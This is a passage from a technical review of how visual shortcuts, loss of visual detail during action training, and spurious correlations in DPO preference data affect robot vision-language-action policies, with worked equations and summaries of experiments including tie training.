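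The same structure occurs in Open X-Embodiment, the pooled collection of robot recordings that supplied OpenVLA's training data. Laboratories collected its parts separately, and Xing and colleagues found that only 165 of its 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one part. In one part, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, at the same time as the robot's task. When the researchers asked three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three instead picked up a drinks can, a task that occurs only in a different part of the data. The researchers did not identify which visual features caused this.

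They also tested π0 on a real arm, after fine-tuning it on 20 demonstrations of placing a bag of tissues on a plate and 20 of placing a snack bag there. Both bags were always on the table, but each task had its own camera. When the cameras were swapped, π0 successfully followed the instruction in 20 per cent of attempts and had a shortcut score of 0.6. The score was 0.8 in a similar experiment with a banana and a watermelon, where both the camera and the tablecloth differed between the tasks.

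### Counting shortcuts

*When Listening Becomes Easier* repeats the LIBERO experiment with more models and replaces the human scores with a fixed rule. A rollout (one run of the policy) counts as a shortcut if, when the gripper first closes, it is closer to the wrong bowl location than to the right one. The shortcut rate is the percentage of swapped rollouts in which the robot attempts the task that matches the camera view.

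The table gives average results in per cent when the two camera positions were furthest apart. The researchers trained each model three times and ran each trained policy 40 times for every combination of task and view. π0.5 is a successor to π0, and SmolVLA is a much smaller model. SmolVLA-V1 is a variant the researchers built on an older image-and-text model.

| Model | Success with original views | Success with swapped views | Shortcut rate |
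|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 |
| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37 | 4 | 45 |

π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA followed the camera view almost every time. SmolVLA never did, but it still failed in 90 per cent of swapped attempts. A large fall in success after a visual change is therefore possible without the policy following the cue at all. The same may be true of the DPO policy's failures on grey, and only a record of what the robot did in each failed attempt could settle the matter.

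All these models trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone does not determine the shortcut rate. Chance in training also matters, as SmolVLA-V1's rate had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across its three training runs. The models did not include OpenVLA, but MiniVLA's result is relevant to it because the two have similar designs.

A second experiment, more similar to the stacking tests, used background colour as the cue. A simulated robot had to place a cube on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right. In the demonstrations, the background was always brown for left placements and white for right placements. When the researchers swapped the colours, π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA-V1 followed the background instead of the instruction in every attempt. SmolVLA again had a shortcut rate of zero but succeeded in only 5 per cent of attempts.

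Background colour can therefore determine which way a cloned policy moves. But in this experiment each colour was paired with a different action, while the stacking demonstrations all had the same white background. The swap experiments show how strongly a policy can depend on background colour when colour predicts the action, and are weaker evidence of how strongly the stacking policies depend on it.

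On a real robot, both policies tested took the shortcut more often when the visual cue was stronger. The researchers first paired a green cup with placements on the right and a purple cup with placements on the left. When the colours were swapped, SmolVLA never took the shortcut and SmolVLA-V1 took it in 17.5 per cent of attempts. The researchers then added a blue towel to the background of every left placement, and the rates rose to 27.5 per cent for SmolVLA and 100 per cent for SmolVLA-V1. Each rate comes from a single training run and 40 attempts with the cues swapped.

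The researchers also looked for signs of the shortcut inside the models. They recorded the numbers that each model computes in its final layer just before it produces an action. Let $h$ be the list of numbers for a swapped example, $c_{\text{task}}$ the average list for training examples with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the average for training examples with the same camera view. The action margin is

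$$\mu = \frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

The action margin is positive when the model's internal state $h$ is closer to the average for the camera view (the cue average) and negative when it is closer to the average for the instruction (the task average). For example, if $h$ is 8 units from the task average and 2 from the cue average, and the averages are 10 units apart, the margin is 0.6. Computing it requires only the first image of each recording, so the robot does not have to move.

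Models with a higher action margin usually had a higher shortcut rate. Across 21 combinations of seven models and three camera separations, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The 21 results are not independent, because each model appears three times. They also compare different cloned policies, so it remains untested whether the action margin would reflect a change that DPO makes to a single policy.

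To find where the camera view enters the computation, the researchers blocked the action tokens from using the image at one layer at a time. In all the models they tested, the image moved the internal state towards the shortcut in early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction moved it back away from the shortcut in later layers. In the models that took the shortcut more often, the instruction moved it back only weakly or pushed it further towards the shortcut. The camera view therefore influences robust policies too, but has less effect on their final action.

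### What action training does to the visual representation

A base policy may also handle visual shifts badly because training on robot actions has damaged the original image-and-text model's ability to recognise what it sees. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the image-and-text model it is built on.

They asked Prismatic and OpenVLA about photographs of cups, bottles and knives and plotted the models' internal representations of the object names. Prismatic's representations formed three separate clusters, while OpenVLA's overlapped. The researchers call this representation collapse, meaning that features that used to distinguish objects have become more alike. They also mapped OpenVLA's attention, the weights that determine how much each image patch contributes to the computation. It was spread over the background and irrelevant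 objects, whereas the attention of Qwen2.5-VL, another image-and-text model, was concentrated on the object in question. Qwen2.5-VL is not OpenVLA's predecessor, so the difference in attention may partly come from their belonging to different model families.

To measure the change more precisely, the researchers kept each model's weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on its visual features to recognise 100 categories of photographs. Accuracy was 79.88 per cent with features from the published OpenVLA model and 77.48 per cent after they had trained it on further demonstrations by behaviour cloning. This extra training resembles the cloning that usually produces a base policy for DPO. The drop of 2.4 points is modest and was measured on photographs, so it gives little indication of how much worse the policy would become at locating blocks.

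The losses were larger when the models had to recognise symbols. Prismatic had to state where a particular sign was in an image, and OpenVLA had to place a carrot on it in simulation. Accuracy fell from 62 per cent for Prismatic to 32 per cent for OpenVLA on weather icons, from 62 to 24 per cent on public information signs, and from 59 to 40 per cent on shapes. On colours, both models scored 69 per cent. Some of the gap may come from OpenVLA having to move an object rather than answer a question, although the researchers made the carrot easy to grasp.

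The researchers suggest that OpenVLA kept its knowledge of colour because colour is useful in robot training. If so, a cloned policy might learn to identify objects mainly by colour, though neither their experiments nor the assembly tests examined this.

Freezing the vision encoder during cloning did not solve the problem. On the generalisation tests, the policy with the frozen encoder succeeded in at most 5 per cent of attempts, compared with 23 to 81 per cent for the normally trained policy. The vision encoder evidently has to adapt to the robot's task, even though it loses some general knowledge in the process.

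Representation collapse and shortcut learning are different faults, but they could reinforce each other. If the policy represented the block less distinctly, the background would become relatively more informative.

### DPO's starting point

DPO starts from the base policy, so the fine-tuned policy begins with the same faults. The reference policy also has them, and the loss penalises reliance on the camera view only if a preference pair exposes it.

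In the stacking experiments, both base policies did almost as well on grey as on white, so any inherited dependence on the white background had little visible effect. But a policy can depend on the background even if its success rates are the same on both. Suppose a robot takes the more probable of two movements, and the base policy gives the right one a probability of 0.70 on white and 0.55 on grey. The robot chooses correctly on both. If DPO changes these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.45, the robot still chooses correctly on white but not on grey. DPO would have widened an existing gap from 0.15 to 0.30, but someone looking only at success rates would think the dependence was new.

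The published results fit equally well whether the base policies already relied on the background or DPO created that dependence. Comparing the probabilities that the base policies gave to the same movements on white and grey backgrounds would help to decide between these explanations, but both stacking studies report only success rates.

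## Why does the DPO loss give weight to features that only correlate with success?

A policy can lower the DPO loss by using any feature that helps separate preferred items from rejected ones, even if that feature doesn't determine which item is better. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026), Moya, Semendinger and colleagues worked out when training makes a simplified policy depend on a spurious feature. They tested their analysis on artificial data and a small language model, not on robots.

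### DPO as logistic regression

The simplified policy is log-linear, meaning that it scores each action with a weighted sum of fixed features. With $\phi$ for the list of features and $\theta$ for their weights, the probability of an action is

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid o,q) = \frac{\exp\left(\theta^\top \phi(o,q,a)\right)}{Z(o,q)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) includes four simulated tasks in which a robot has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes, which also differ in colour. Size is the causal feature and colour is the spurious one. Suppose a log-linear policy for one of these tasks uses two features of an action, the size of the cube the robot reaches for and how red that cube is.

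Write $\Delta\phi$ for the preferred action's features minus the rejected action's, and $\tilde\theta$ for the change in the weights since the start of preference training. Both actions in a pair share the same picture and instruction, so $Z$ cancels and the preference margin is simply $m = \tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi\right).$$

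This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Here the inputs are the differences in size and redness, and the outcome is which action is labelled as preferred.

The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\left(1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\right)\Delta\phi.$$

When training starts, $\tilde\theta$ is zero and the bracket equals 1/2. The gradient averaged over all pairs is therefore $-\frac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $\Delta\phi$. The first step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, adds $\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\mu$ to the weights. If the preferred cube is redder on average, this first update increases the weight on redness in proportion to the average difference in redness.

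Other research on language models supports this. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) derives an upper limit on how fast DPO can change a model's weights, and this limit is higher when the preferred and rejected examples are easier to tell apart. In measurements on five behaviours, the weights did change faster for behaviours whose examples were easier to tell apart. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) drops the assumption that the labels follow a particular statistical model. It finds that DPO moves probability towards answers that are more common among the preferred examples than among the rejected ones, regardless of why they are more common.

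### Where the weights settle

The first step does not determine the final weights. As the margins grow, pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have less influence, and features that carry the same information start to share the credit. To find where this process ends, Moya and colleagues replace the curve $1-\sigma(z)$ with the straight line $\frac{1}{2}-\frac{z}{4}$. The error is below 0.02 as long as the scaled margin $z=\beta m$ stays between −1 and 1. The average gradient is then

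$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\tilde\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top\right],$$

and it equals zero when

$$\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the second moments of the differences. For the cubes, its diagonal entries are the average squared differences in size and in redness. The off-diagonal entry, or cross-moment, is the average product of the two differences. It is positive if the larger cube in a pair tends to be redder.

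Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the preferred cube be larger by 0.10 units on average and redder by 0.08. Both average squared differences are 1, and the cross-moment is 0.2. The solution is

$$\beta\tilde\theta^\star = 2\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.10\\ 0.08\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.175\\ 0.125\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a new pair, the better action reaches for a cube that is 0.5 units larger but 1 unit less red than the other cube. The pair's scaled margin is $0.175 \times 0.5 - 0.125 \times 1 = -0.0375$, which is negative, so training has shifted probability towards the smaller, redder cube. The robot may still pick the right cube if the base policy favoured it strongly enough.

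The linear approximation is safe here because a typical scaled margin in the training data is only about 0.23. Changing $\beta$ would not correct the mistake, because it multiplies the weights on size and redness by the same factor.

### Mean bias and correlation

The solution agrees with the paper's Theorem 4.1. Under the same approximation, and if $\Sigma$ is invertible, the theorem gives two conditions that each generally lead to a non-zero spurious weight. The first is mean spurious bias, in which the preferred items have more of the spurious feature on average. The second is a non-zero cross-moment between causal and spurious differences. Moya and colleagues call the effect of the second condition correlation leakage, because weight that belongs to the causal feature ends up on the spurious one.

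For one causal feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the spurious weight is

$$\beta\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2\left(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c\right)}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

In the cube example, mean bias contributes 0.167 and leakage contributes −0.042, for a total of 0.125. The leakage term is negative because size already accounts for part of the preferred cubes' extra redness. If the preferred cubes were no redder than the rejected ones on average, only the leakage would remain, and the policy would learn to slightly avoid red cubes.

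In one case, the formula gives a spurious weight of zero even though the two features are correlated. This happens when $\mu_s = \frac{\Sigma_{cs}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,\mu_c$, which here means an average redness difference of $0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.02$. The data would have this average if the labels depended only on size and the average redness difference rose in proportion to the size difference. DPO would then learn a weight of 0.20 for size and zero for redness. The redness weight of 0.125 in the example comes entirely from the remaining 0.06 of the average redness difference, which size does not explain.

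If labels follow the logistic formula with weight only on causal features, and the policy measures those features accurately, logistic regression with unlimited data recovers the right weights, including zero for every spurious feature. A spurious feature therefore usually keeps its weight only if it helps predict the labels beyond what the policy's causal features already predict. The person labelling the pairs may slightly prefer red, or the recordings may favour it for some other reason. The policy may also measure size poorly. If a blurred image makes size hard to judge but leaves colour clear, redness still helps predict the true size, so using it lowers the loss.

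Training can also stop before later updates remove the weight that early ones give to a spurious feature. In the case where only size affects the labels, the mean differences are 0.10 for size and 0.02 for redness, so the first update gives redness a fifth of the weight that it gives size. Moya and colleagues simulated labels that depended on five causal features but not on five correlated spurious ones. The spurious weights first grew and then shrank, but after 15,000 steps they were still above the predicted level. The researchers attribute this to margins that had grown too large for the approximation.

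### Why more pairs of the same kind do not help

Collecting ten times as many pairs in the same way makes the averages in $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ more precise but does not change their expected values, so the cube policy still ends up with weights of 0.175 and 0.125.

Moya and colleagues express this by splitting the policy's shortfall in new conditions into two parts. The estimation error comes from having a limited sample and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The shift error is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new conditions, and it remains however large the sample. If only the spurious statistics change, the average log-likelihood of the correct preferences changes by approximately

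$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\left(\mu_s^{\text{new}}-\mu_s^{\text{train}}\right).$$

The spurious weight therefore does no harm while the old correlation lasts. In the cube example, the average scaled margin during training is 0.0275, with size contributing 0.0175 and redness 0.010. If redness stops favouring either action, the average falls to 0.0175. If the correlation reverses, it falls to 0.0075. Even when redness adds nothing on average, its effect still varies from pair to pair and can make the policy prefer the wrong action in a close comparison.

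In a simulation with 200 to 50,000 training pairs, accuracy rose slightly with more data as long as the correlation held. When the researchers reversed the correlation, accuracy levelled off just below chance.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a different failure that also persists with unlimited data. In its example, a model chooses among three answers, and DPO lowers the expected reward even though the labels follow the statistical model that DPO assumes. In both analyses, the outcome depends more on the mix of comparisons than on their number. Here, DPO moves the policy in the right direction when comparisons between the first two answers far outnumber the rest, but other proportions can make DPO move it the opposite way.

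### Adding balanced ties

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good items that differ in their spurious features to the training data. They choose the "preferred" item in each of these pairs at random and leave the DPO loss unchanged.

Random labels on tied pairs are useful because a wrong preference raises the DPO loss more than an equally strong right one lowers it. Suppose two cubes are the same size and the policy favours the redder one with a scaled margin of 1. The loss is 0.313 if the random label agrees with the policy and 1.313 if it disagrees. The average is 0.813, compared with 0.693 for a policy that favours neither cube. The policy can reduce its average loss on ties only by treating the two cubes more alike, so it learns to give less weight to redness. The weight on size has no effect on these pairs, because the cubes are the same size.

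Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture. Ties have a mean difference of zero, and they add second moments only for the spurious features. The weights therefore settle at

$$\tilde\theta^\star_{\text{mix}} = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\left(\alpha\Sigma+(1-\alpha)\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\right)^{-1}\mu.$$

The table applies this to the cubes, with an average squared redness difference of 1 among the ties. The last column gives the scaled margin for the earlier test pair, in which the better cube is larger but less red.

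| Training data | Size weight × β | Redness weight × β | Margin on test pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 0.175 | 0.125 | −0.038 |
| Half ties | 0.188 | 0.061 | 0.033 |
| Nine-tenths ties | 0.198 | 0.012 | 0.087 |

The policy ranks the test pair correctly when half of the data is replaced by ties. The weight on size also moves towards 0.20, the value it would have if the policy could not see colour. In a simulation with five causal and five spurious features, adding ties brought the causal weights about 80 per cent closer to the values they would have had without the spurious features.

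If the spurious second moments are equal in every direction, with size $\lambda_0$ in the ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in the ties, the theory limits the remaining spurious weight to a fraction

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of its original value. For the half-and-half mixture of cubes, the limit is 0.50 and the actual fraction is 0.49. Ties with a larger spurious contrast work better. If $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$, making 30 per cent of the data ties cuts the weight to about a third.

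The guarantee depends on an extra assumption about how the ties interact with the correlations in the ordinary pairs, since badly chosen ties could strengthen some spurious weights. The tied items do not have to be exactly equal in quality. In another simulation, ties with small causal differences still reduced the spurious weights almost as predicted.

### Tests on neural networks and a language model

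A neural network builds its own features, so the formulas no longer apply exactly. To test whether the same pattern appears, Moya and colleagues generated artificial items with a hidden quality score and derived causal and spurious features from that score. They passed all the features through a fixed random network, which mixed the two groups together. They then trained a second network on preference pairs of these mixed inputs, using the same type of loss.

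When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, the network chose the better item only about 25 per cent of the time, and it did no better with 128,000 training pairs than with 2,000. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the network was following the spurious features even when they favoured the worse item. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy rose to about 70 per cent with the larger training sets but changed little with the smallest ones.

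In the experiment, one spurious feature had a noise level of 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the causal features. It therefore predicted quality more reliably during training, which strongly favoured learning the shortcut. The result supports the argument about poorly measured causal features, but it does not show how often real preference data contains such a reliable shortcut.

For the language model test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 5,000 comparisons between pairs of invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also included irrelevant details such as the street number, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In the training data, these details had a 0.99 correlation with quality.

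The researchers then tested the model on 2,000 pairs with the same correlation, 2,000 with the correlation removed and 2,000 with it reversed. They repeated the training with ties making up 30 per cent of the data. In the informative ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the most favourable irrelevant details and the other had the least favourable. In the uninformative ties, the irrelevant details still correlated with quality, so two nearly equal hotels had similar details. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

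| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With uninformative ties | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With informative ties | 92 | 83 | 87 |

After ordinary DPO, accuracy fell by 28 points when the correlation reversed. Adding informative ties prevented most of that drop without reducing accuracy in the original conditions. The researchers added the ties to the full set of ordinary pairs, so the models trained with ties also saw more data. But the two versions trained with ties saw the same amount of data, and the one with informative ties scored ten points higher under reversal, so that difference must come from the kind of ties. When the correlation was removed, the two versions scored almost the same, so most of the gain in that condition does not depend on a strong contrast in the irrelevant details.

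A small remaining spurious weight would explain why the model with informative ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. In the reversed data, hotels of similar quality also have similar irrelevant details, such as lobby size, so a weak preference for large lobbies rarely changes the ranking. That same preference can decide the comparison once the correlation is removed, because two hotels of similar quality can then have very different lobbies.

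In a further test, accuracy under reversal rose from 64 per cent without ties to 86 per cent when ties made up half of the data. About half of that gain came from the first 10 per cent of ties.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered performance in translation and summarisation. Modified losses that assign a probability to a tied judgment avoided this. The hotel test was unusually favourable to tie training because it had a strong, known correlation to remove. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) tries to choose the most useful ties from a fixed pool.

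### What carries over to robot policies

No one has tested the theory on a VLA, but an earlier study of preference learning on simulated robots found a similar problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used the logistic loss to train reward models on comparisons between whole attempts, then used reinforcement learning to train policies to maximise the learned reward. The tasks were moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

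Trained on 52,326 comparisons per task, the reward models ranked 93 to 98 per cent of unseen test pairs correctly. But policies trained on these models succeeded in only 10 per cent of attempts at reaching, 60 per cent at feeding and 1 per cent at scratching, compared with 83, 99 and 97 per cent for policies trained on the true reward.

In most recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving towards the mouth also meant moving towards the back of the head. The reward model relied on this direction of movement instead of the distance to the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon past the person's face and behind the head. In the reaching task, success fell almost steadily as the researchers left in more irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles.

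These results confirm that comparisons between robot attempts can leave a model relying on the wrong features, even when it ranks held-out pairs almost perfectly. However, the results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in DPO. The reward models received positions and speeds as numbers rather than camera images. Reinforcement learning also searches for behaviour that scores highly, which took the robots into situations that the comparisons had not covered, whereas offline DPO involves no such search.

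A VLA also departs from the theory because its features are not fixed. DPO may change how the model represents a block as well as how much weight it gives the block's position. The log-linear analysis covers only the change in weights, so it does not apply to the other possible cause of the grey-background failures, which is that the model locates the blocks less accurately.

The small-margin assumption fails more easily for whole attempts than for single actions. Suppose that TPO makes each of 100 preferred actions 10 per cent more likely and each of 100 rejected actions 10 per cent less likely. The margin is then about 20, or 2 after scaling by $\beta = 0.1$. For a scaled margin of 2, the straight-line approximation gives 1.0 for $\sigma$, while the true value is 0.88. In one simulation with margins well above 1, the formula underestimated the spurious weights. Moya and colleagues corrected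 the formula by multiplying all the weights by the same factor, which left the predicted balance between causal and spurious features unchanged.

The theory does not imply that DPO is worse than behaviour cloning either, and the hotel experiment had no supervised baseline. In 2025, researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO by training language models on artificial tasks in mathematics, instruction following and question answering, with the spurious correlation set at either 10 or 90 per cent. The preference methods were sometimes more robust than supervised fine-tuning. On this evidence, using a preference loss is not enough to predict that a robot policy will become more sensitive to the background. If a policy does so after DPO, the explanation would have to involve its particular preference pairs or training setup.

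Two hotels in a pair can have different lobbies, but two actions proposed for the same camera image share the same background, including the table. In a log-linear policy, a feature with the same value for both actions cancels out of $\Delta\phi$, so DPO leaves its weight unchanged. Table colour can affect a comparison only if the policy combines it with features of the actions, or if the two items in the pair come with different images.

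## How can a background influence a comparison between two actions?

Even when the two items in a pair have different images, the background can influence the comparison only if it makes some actions more likely relative to others. For each image, the probabilities a policy assigns to actions add up to 1. If a grey table raises the score of every action by the same amount, those probabilities stay the same, so the table's colour does not affect the DPO comparison.

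### Features of the image alone

Write the policy's score for an action as $f(o,q,a)+g(o)$, where $g$ depends only on the image. The probability of the action is then

$$\pi(a \mid o,q)=\frac{e^{f(o,q,a)+g(o)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{f(o,q,a')+g(o)}}=\frac{e^{f(o,q,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{f(o,q,a')}}.$$

The factor $e^{g(o)}$ appears in every term, so it cancels. OpenVLA outputs an action as seven tokens, and the same cancellation happens at each token.

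Two attempts on different tables may seem to escape this. For a log-linear policy, the preference margin was $\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$, and $\Delta\phi$ includes a difference in colour if one table is white and the other grey. But that formula holds only when both actions belong to the same image, because only then, as *Selective Tie Learning* points out, does the normalisation term drop out. With different images, and leaving out the instruction for brevity, the margin is

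$$m=\tilde\theta^\top\left(\phi(o_w,a_w)-\phi(o_l,a_l)\right)-\left(\log\frac{Z_\theta(o_w)}{Z_{\text{ref}}(o_w)}-\log\frac{Z_\theta(o_l)}{Z_{\text{ref}}(o_l)}\right).$$

Suppose a feature equals 1 for every action on a white table and 0 for every action on a grey one, and training raises its weight by 2. If the preferred action was taken on the white table, the first part of the margin rises by 2. But $\log Z_\theta(o_w)$ also rises by 2, so the margin does not change. In TPO, this cancellation happens at every step of both attempts.

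Different images cause another problem. DPO leaves out the part of the reward that depends only on the image and the instruction, because both items in a pair are supposed to share it. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song et al., 2025) points out that this term does not cancel when the images differ. The paper criticises methods that pair one written answer with two images, but the same algebra applies to robot attempts in two scenes. If attempts on a grey table fail more often because the blocks are harder to see, the missing term should account for that. Without the term, training can fit the labels only by changing the probabilities of actions.

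Zhang and colleagues derive TPO assuming that both attempts start from the same state. But their procedure ranks attempts by task, which does not by itself guarantee that the attempts start from the same state. Xia and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect paired attempts under identical conditions in the real world.

### Combinations of background and action

A feature such as "grey table and move left" has different values for moving left and moving right, so it does not cancel when the two actions are compared. Suppose a robot's policy gives "left" a weight of 1 and "grey table and left" a weight of −1.5. The probability of moving left is then $\sigma(1)=0.73$ on a white table and $\sigma(-0.5)=0.38$ on a grey one. Changing the table from white to grey therefore makes right the more likely choice, whatever weight the policy gives to "grey table" alone.

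Such combinations arise easily in a VLA. The model's last layer scores each token by multiplying two lists of numbers, one computed from the image and instruction and the other specific to that token. If a grey table changes the first list, it will usually change the scores of different action tokens by different amounts, and only the part of the change shared by all the tokens cancels out.

A policy can learn a weight for the combination of table colour and action even if every preference pair was recorded on a white table. In that data, "left" and "white table and left" always have the same value, so the pairs can't be used to separate their effects. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, say by 0.4 each, which raises the log-odds of moving left by 0.8 on the white table. The effect on a grey table depends on how the policy represents colour. If white is 1, the log-odds rise by 0.4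 when grey is 0, stay the same when grey is −1, and fall by 0.4 when grey is −2.

In the first two cases, the policy improves less on grey than on white, or not at all. It becomes worse on grey than the base policy only in the last case. The decline that Zhu and colleagues found on an unseen grey background would therefore require grey to reverse the learned change rather than just weaken it. No one has measured whether OpenVLA represents table colours in a way that would cause this reversal.

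### Rejected actions made from noise

In the DPO baseline of Xia and colleagues, both actions in a pair belong to the same image, and the noise added to the base policy's action does not depend on the table. The noise averages out over many pairs, so the average difference between the preferred and rejected actions is the average difference between the recorded actions and the base policy's actions without noise.

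The difference between the two actions can depend on the background. If the people who corrected the robot usually steered further left than the base policy would have, but only on grey tables, the pairs favour moving left on grey tables. If the same correction was needed on every table, the pairs favour moving left in general. Because both actions in a pair share the same image, the table colour alone cannot distinguish them, but the data can still associate a colour with a direction of movement.

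Noise can also produce comparisons that a policy can settle without using the image. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference between two answers into a part that exists without the image and a part that the image adds. For two robot actions, the split is

$$\log\frac{\pi(a_w\mid o,q)}{\pi(a_l\mid o,q)}=\log\frac{\pi(a_w\mid q)}{\pi(a_l\mid q)}+\Delta_{\text{image}}.$$

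A sudden twist of the wrist is wrong in almost any scene. If noise produces many such movements, the policy can lower the loss by making unusual movements less likely in every scene. This increases the first term but teaches the policy little about where the blocks are. This effect could explain why artificial mistakes make poor training data, but not why the policy would do worse on a grey background than on a white one.

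### Actions before and after a human takes over

In Xia and colleagues' TPO pairs, the good and bad actions come from different moments, so their images differ. Within one recording, the table stays the same, but the gripper moves and a block may tip over. These changes are partly causal, since a tipped block requires a different movement.

Table colour becomes informative when the data mixes recordings from different tables. In the grey-background test, the 20 trajectories with human interventions showed a grey table and the 20 demonstrations a white one, so a model could identify an image's source from the colour, as it could from the camera view in the experiments by Xing and colleagues. The colour is also correlated with the labels, because only the grey recordings contain actions that led to an intervention.

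The imbalance can be large. For their method, Xia and colleagues filled each training batch with 50 per cent expert actions, 25 per cent human corrections and 25 per cent failures. If all the expert actions came from the white demonstrations and everything else was grey, half of the grey examples would be undesirable and none of the white ones would be.

This suggests a way in which the mixture could harm a policy, although nobody has tested it. To pick up a block, the robot has to lower its gripper, and the ten actions labelled undesirable before a takeover may include several correct lowering movements. Suppose that training pairs a lowering movement from a white demonstration, as the preferred item, with the same movement from a grey failure. The reference policy gives the movement a probability of 0.6 in both images. If training raises this to 0.7 on both tables, the margin stays at zero.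 If it raises the probability to 0.7 on white and lowers it to 0.5 on grey, the margin is

$$m=\log\frac{0.7}{0.6}-\log\frac{0.5}{0.6}=0.336,$$

and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.676. In this example, the policy can lower the loss only by treating the same movement differently on the two tables. Pairs that include correct lowering movements on grey among the preferred items would work against this.

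Xia and colleagues avoided a similar error in their method. The gripper is often in the same state in good and bad actions, so they did not penalise the gripper token in undesirable examples.

Corrections could also create a false association between the table's colour and lifting, even when both actions in a pair share an image. A person takes over when the gripper is in the wrong place and may begin by lifting it. Suppose lifting is right in 30 per cent of the grey training images and 5 per cent of the white ones. Suppose also that the policy receives an unclear view of the gripper, and that this kind of view is three times as common when the gripper needs lifting as when it does not. Bayes' rule then gives a 56 per cent probability that lifting is right on the grey table, compared with 14 per cent on the white one. A policy that cannot judge the gripper's position well would therefore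 predict the recorded actions better by using the table's colour. In a later test where the gripper is misplaced equally often on both tables, the policy would lift too often on grey.

The published results give this explanation little support. The KTO and APO policies were trained on the same kind of mixture, with labels that tie failure to the grey table, but neither scored below the base policy on grey. The TPO policy lost no more on grey than on white. The mixture also cannot explain the loss that Zhu and colleagues found, because their policy had not been trained on grey. If the mixture contributed to the loss in the study by Xia and colleagues, it must have interacted with something specific to the DPO run, such as the noisy rejected actions.

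### Successful and failed attempts

When the pairs consist of whole attempts, a visual feature can predict the label because some scenes are harder than others. Xia and colleagues' base policy succeeded in 44 per cent of assembly attempts with red pieces and 10 per cent with wood-grained ones. If somebody recorded 100 attempts with each at those rates, red pieces would appear in 81 per cent of the successes but only 38 per cent of the failures. Red would predict success even though nobody had chosen the data to favour it. The imbalance would be much smaller for the two stacking backgrounds, where the base policy's success rates were almost equal. The white background would appear in 52 per cent of the successes and 48 per cent of the failures.

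Zhang and colleagues collected their real-robot training data in one environment, so differences between environments could not create this correlation in their experiment.

Different success rates do not necessarily harm the policy. For any image, the policy's probabilities satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid o,q)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid o,q)=0,$$

where $\nabla\log\pi$ is the change in the weights that makes an action more likely. Suppose the robot chooses actions at random according to the reference policy's probabilities, and training rejects every action on the grey table. Training then pushes down likely actions often, and unlikely ones rarely but more strongly. On average these pushes cancel in the first update. If some actions lead to failure more often than others, the remaining push is away from those actions, which is what training should achieve.

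The cancellation fails if the robot always takes its most probable action, because rejecting that action pushes the policy away from its usual behaviour whether or not the action was a mistake. It also fails if a person or another policy chose the actions, and it is exact only for the first update. Without exact cancellation, a surplus of failures on grey could make the robot's normal behaviour on grey less likely, including the movements it got right.

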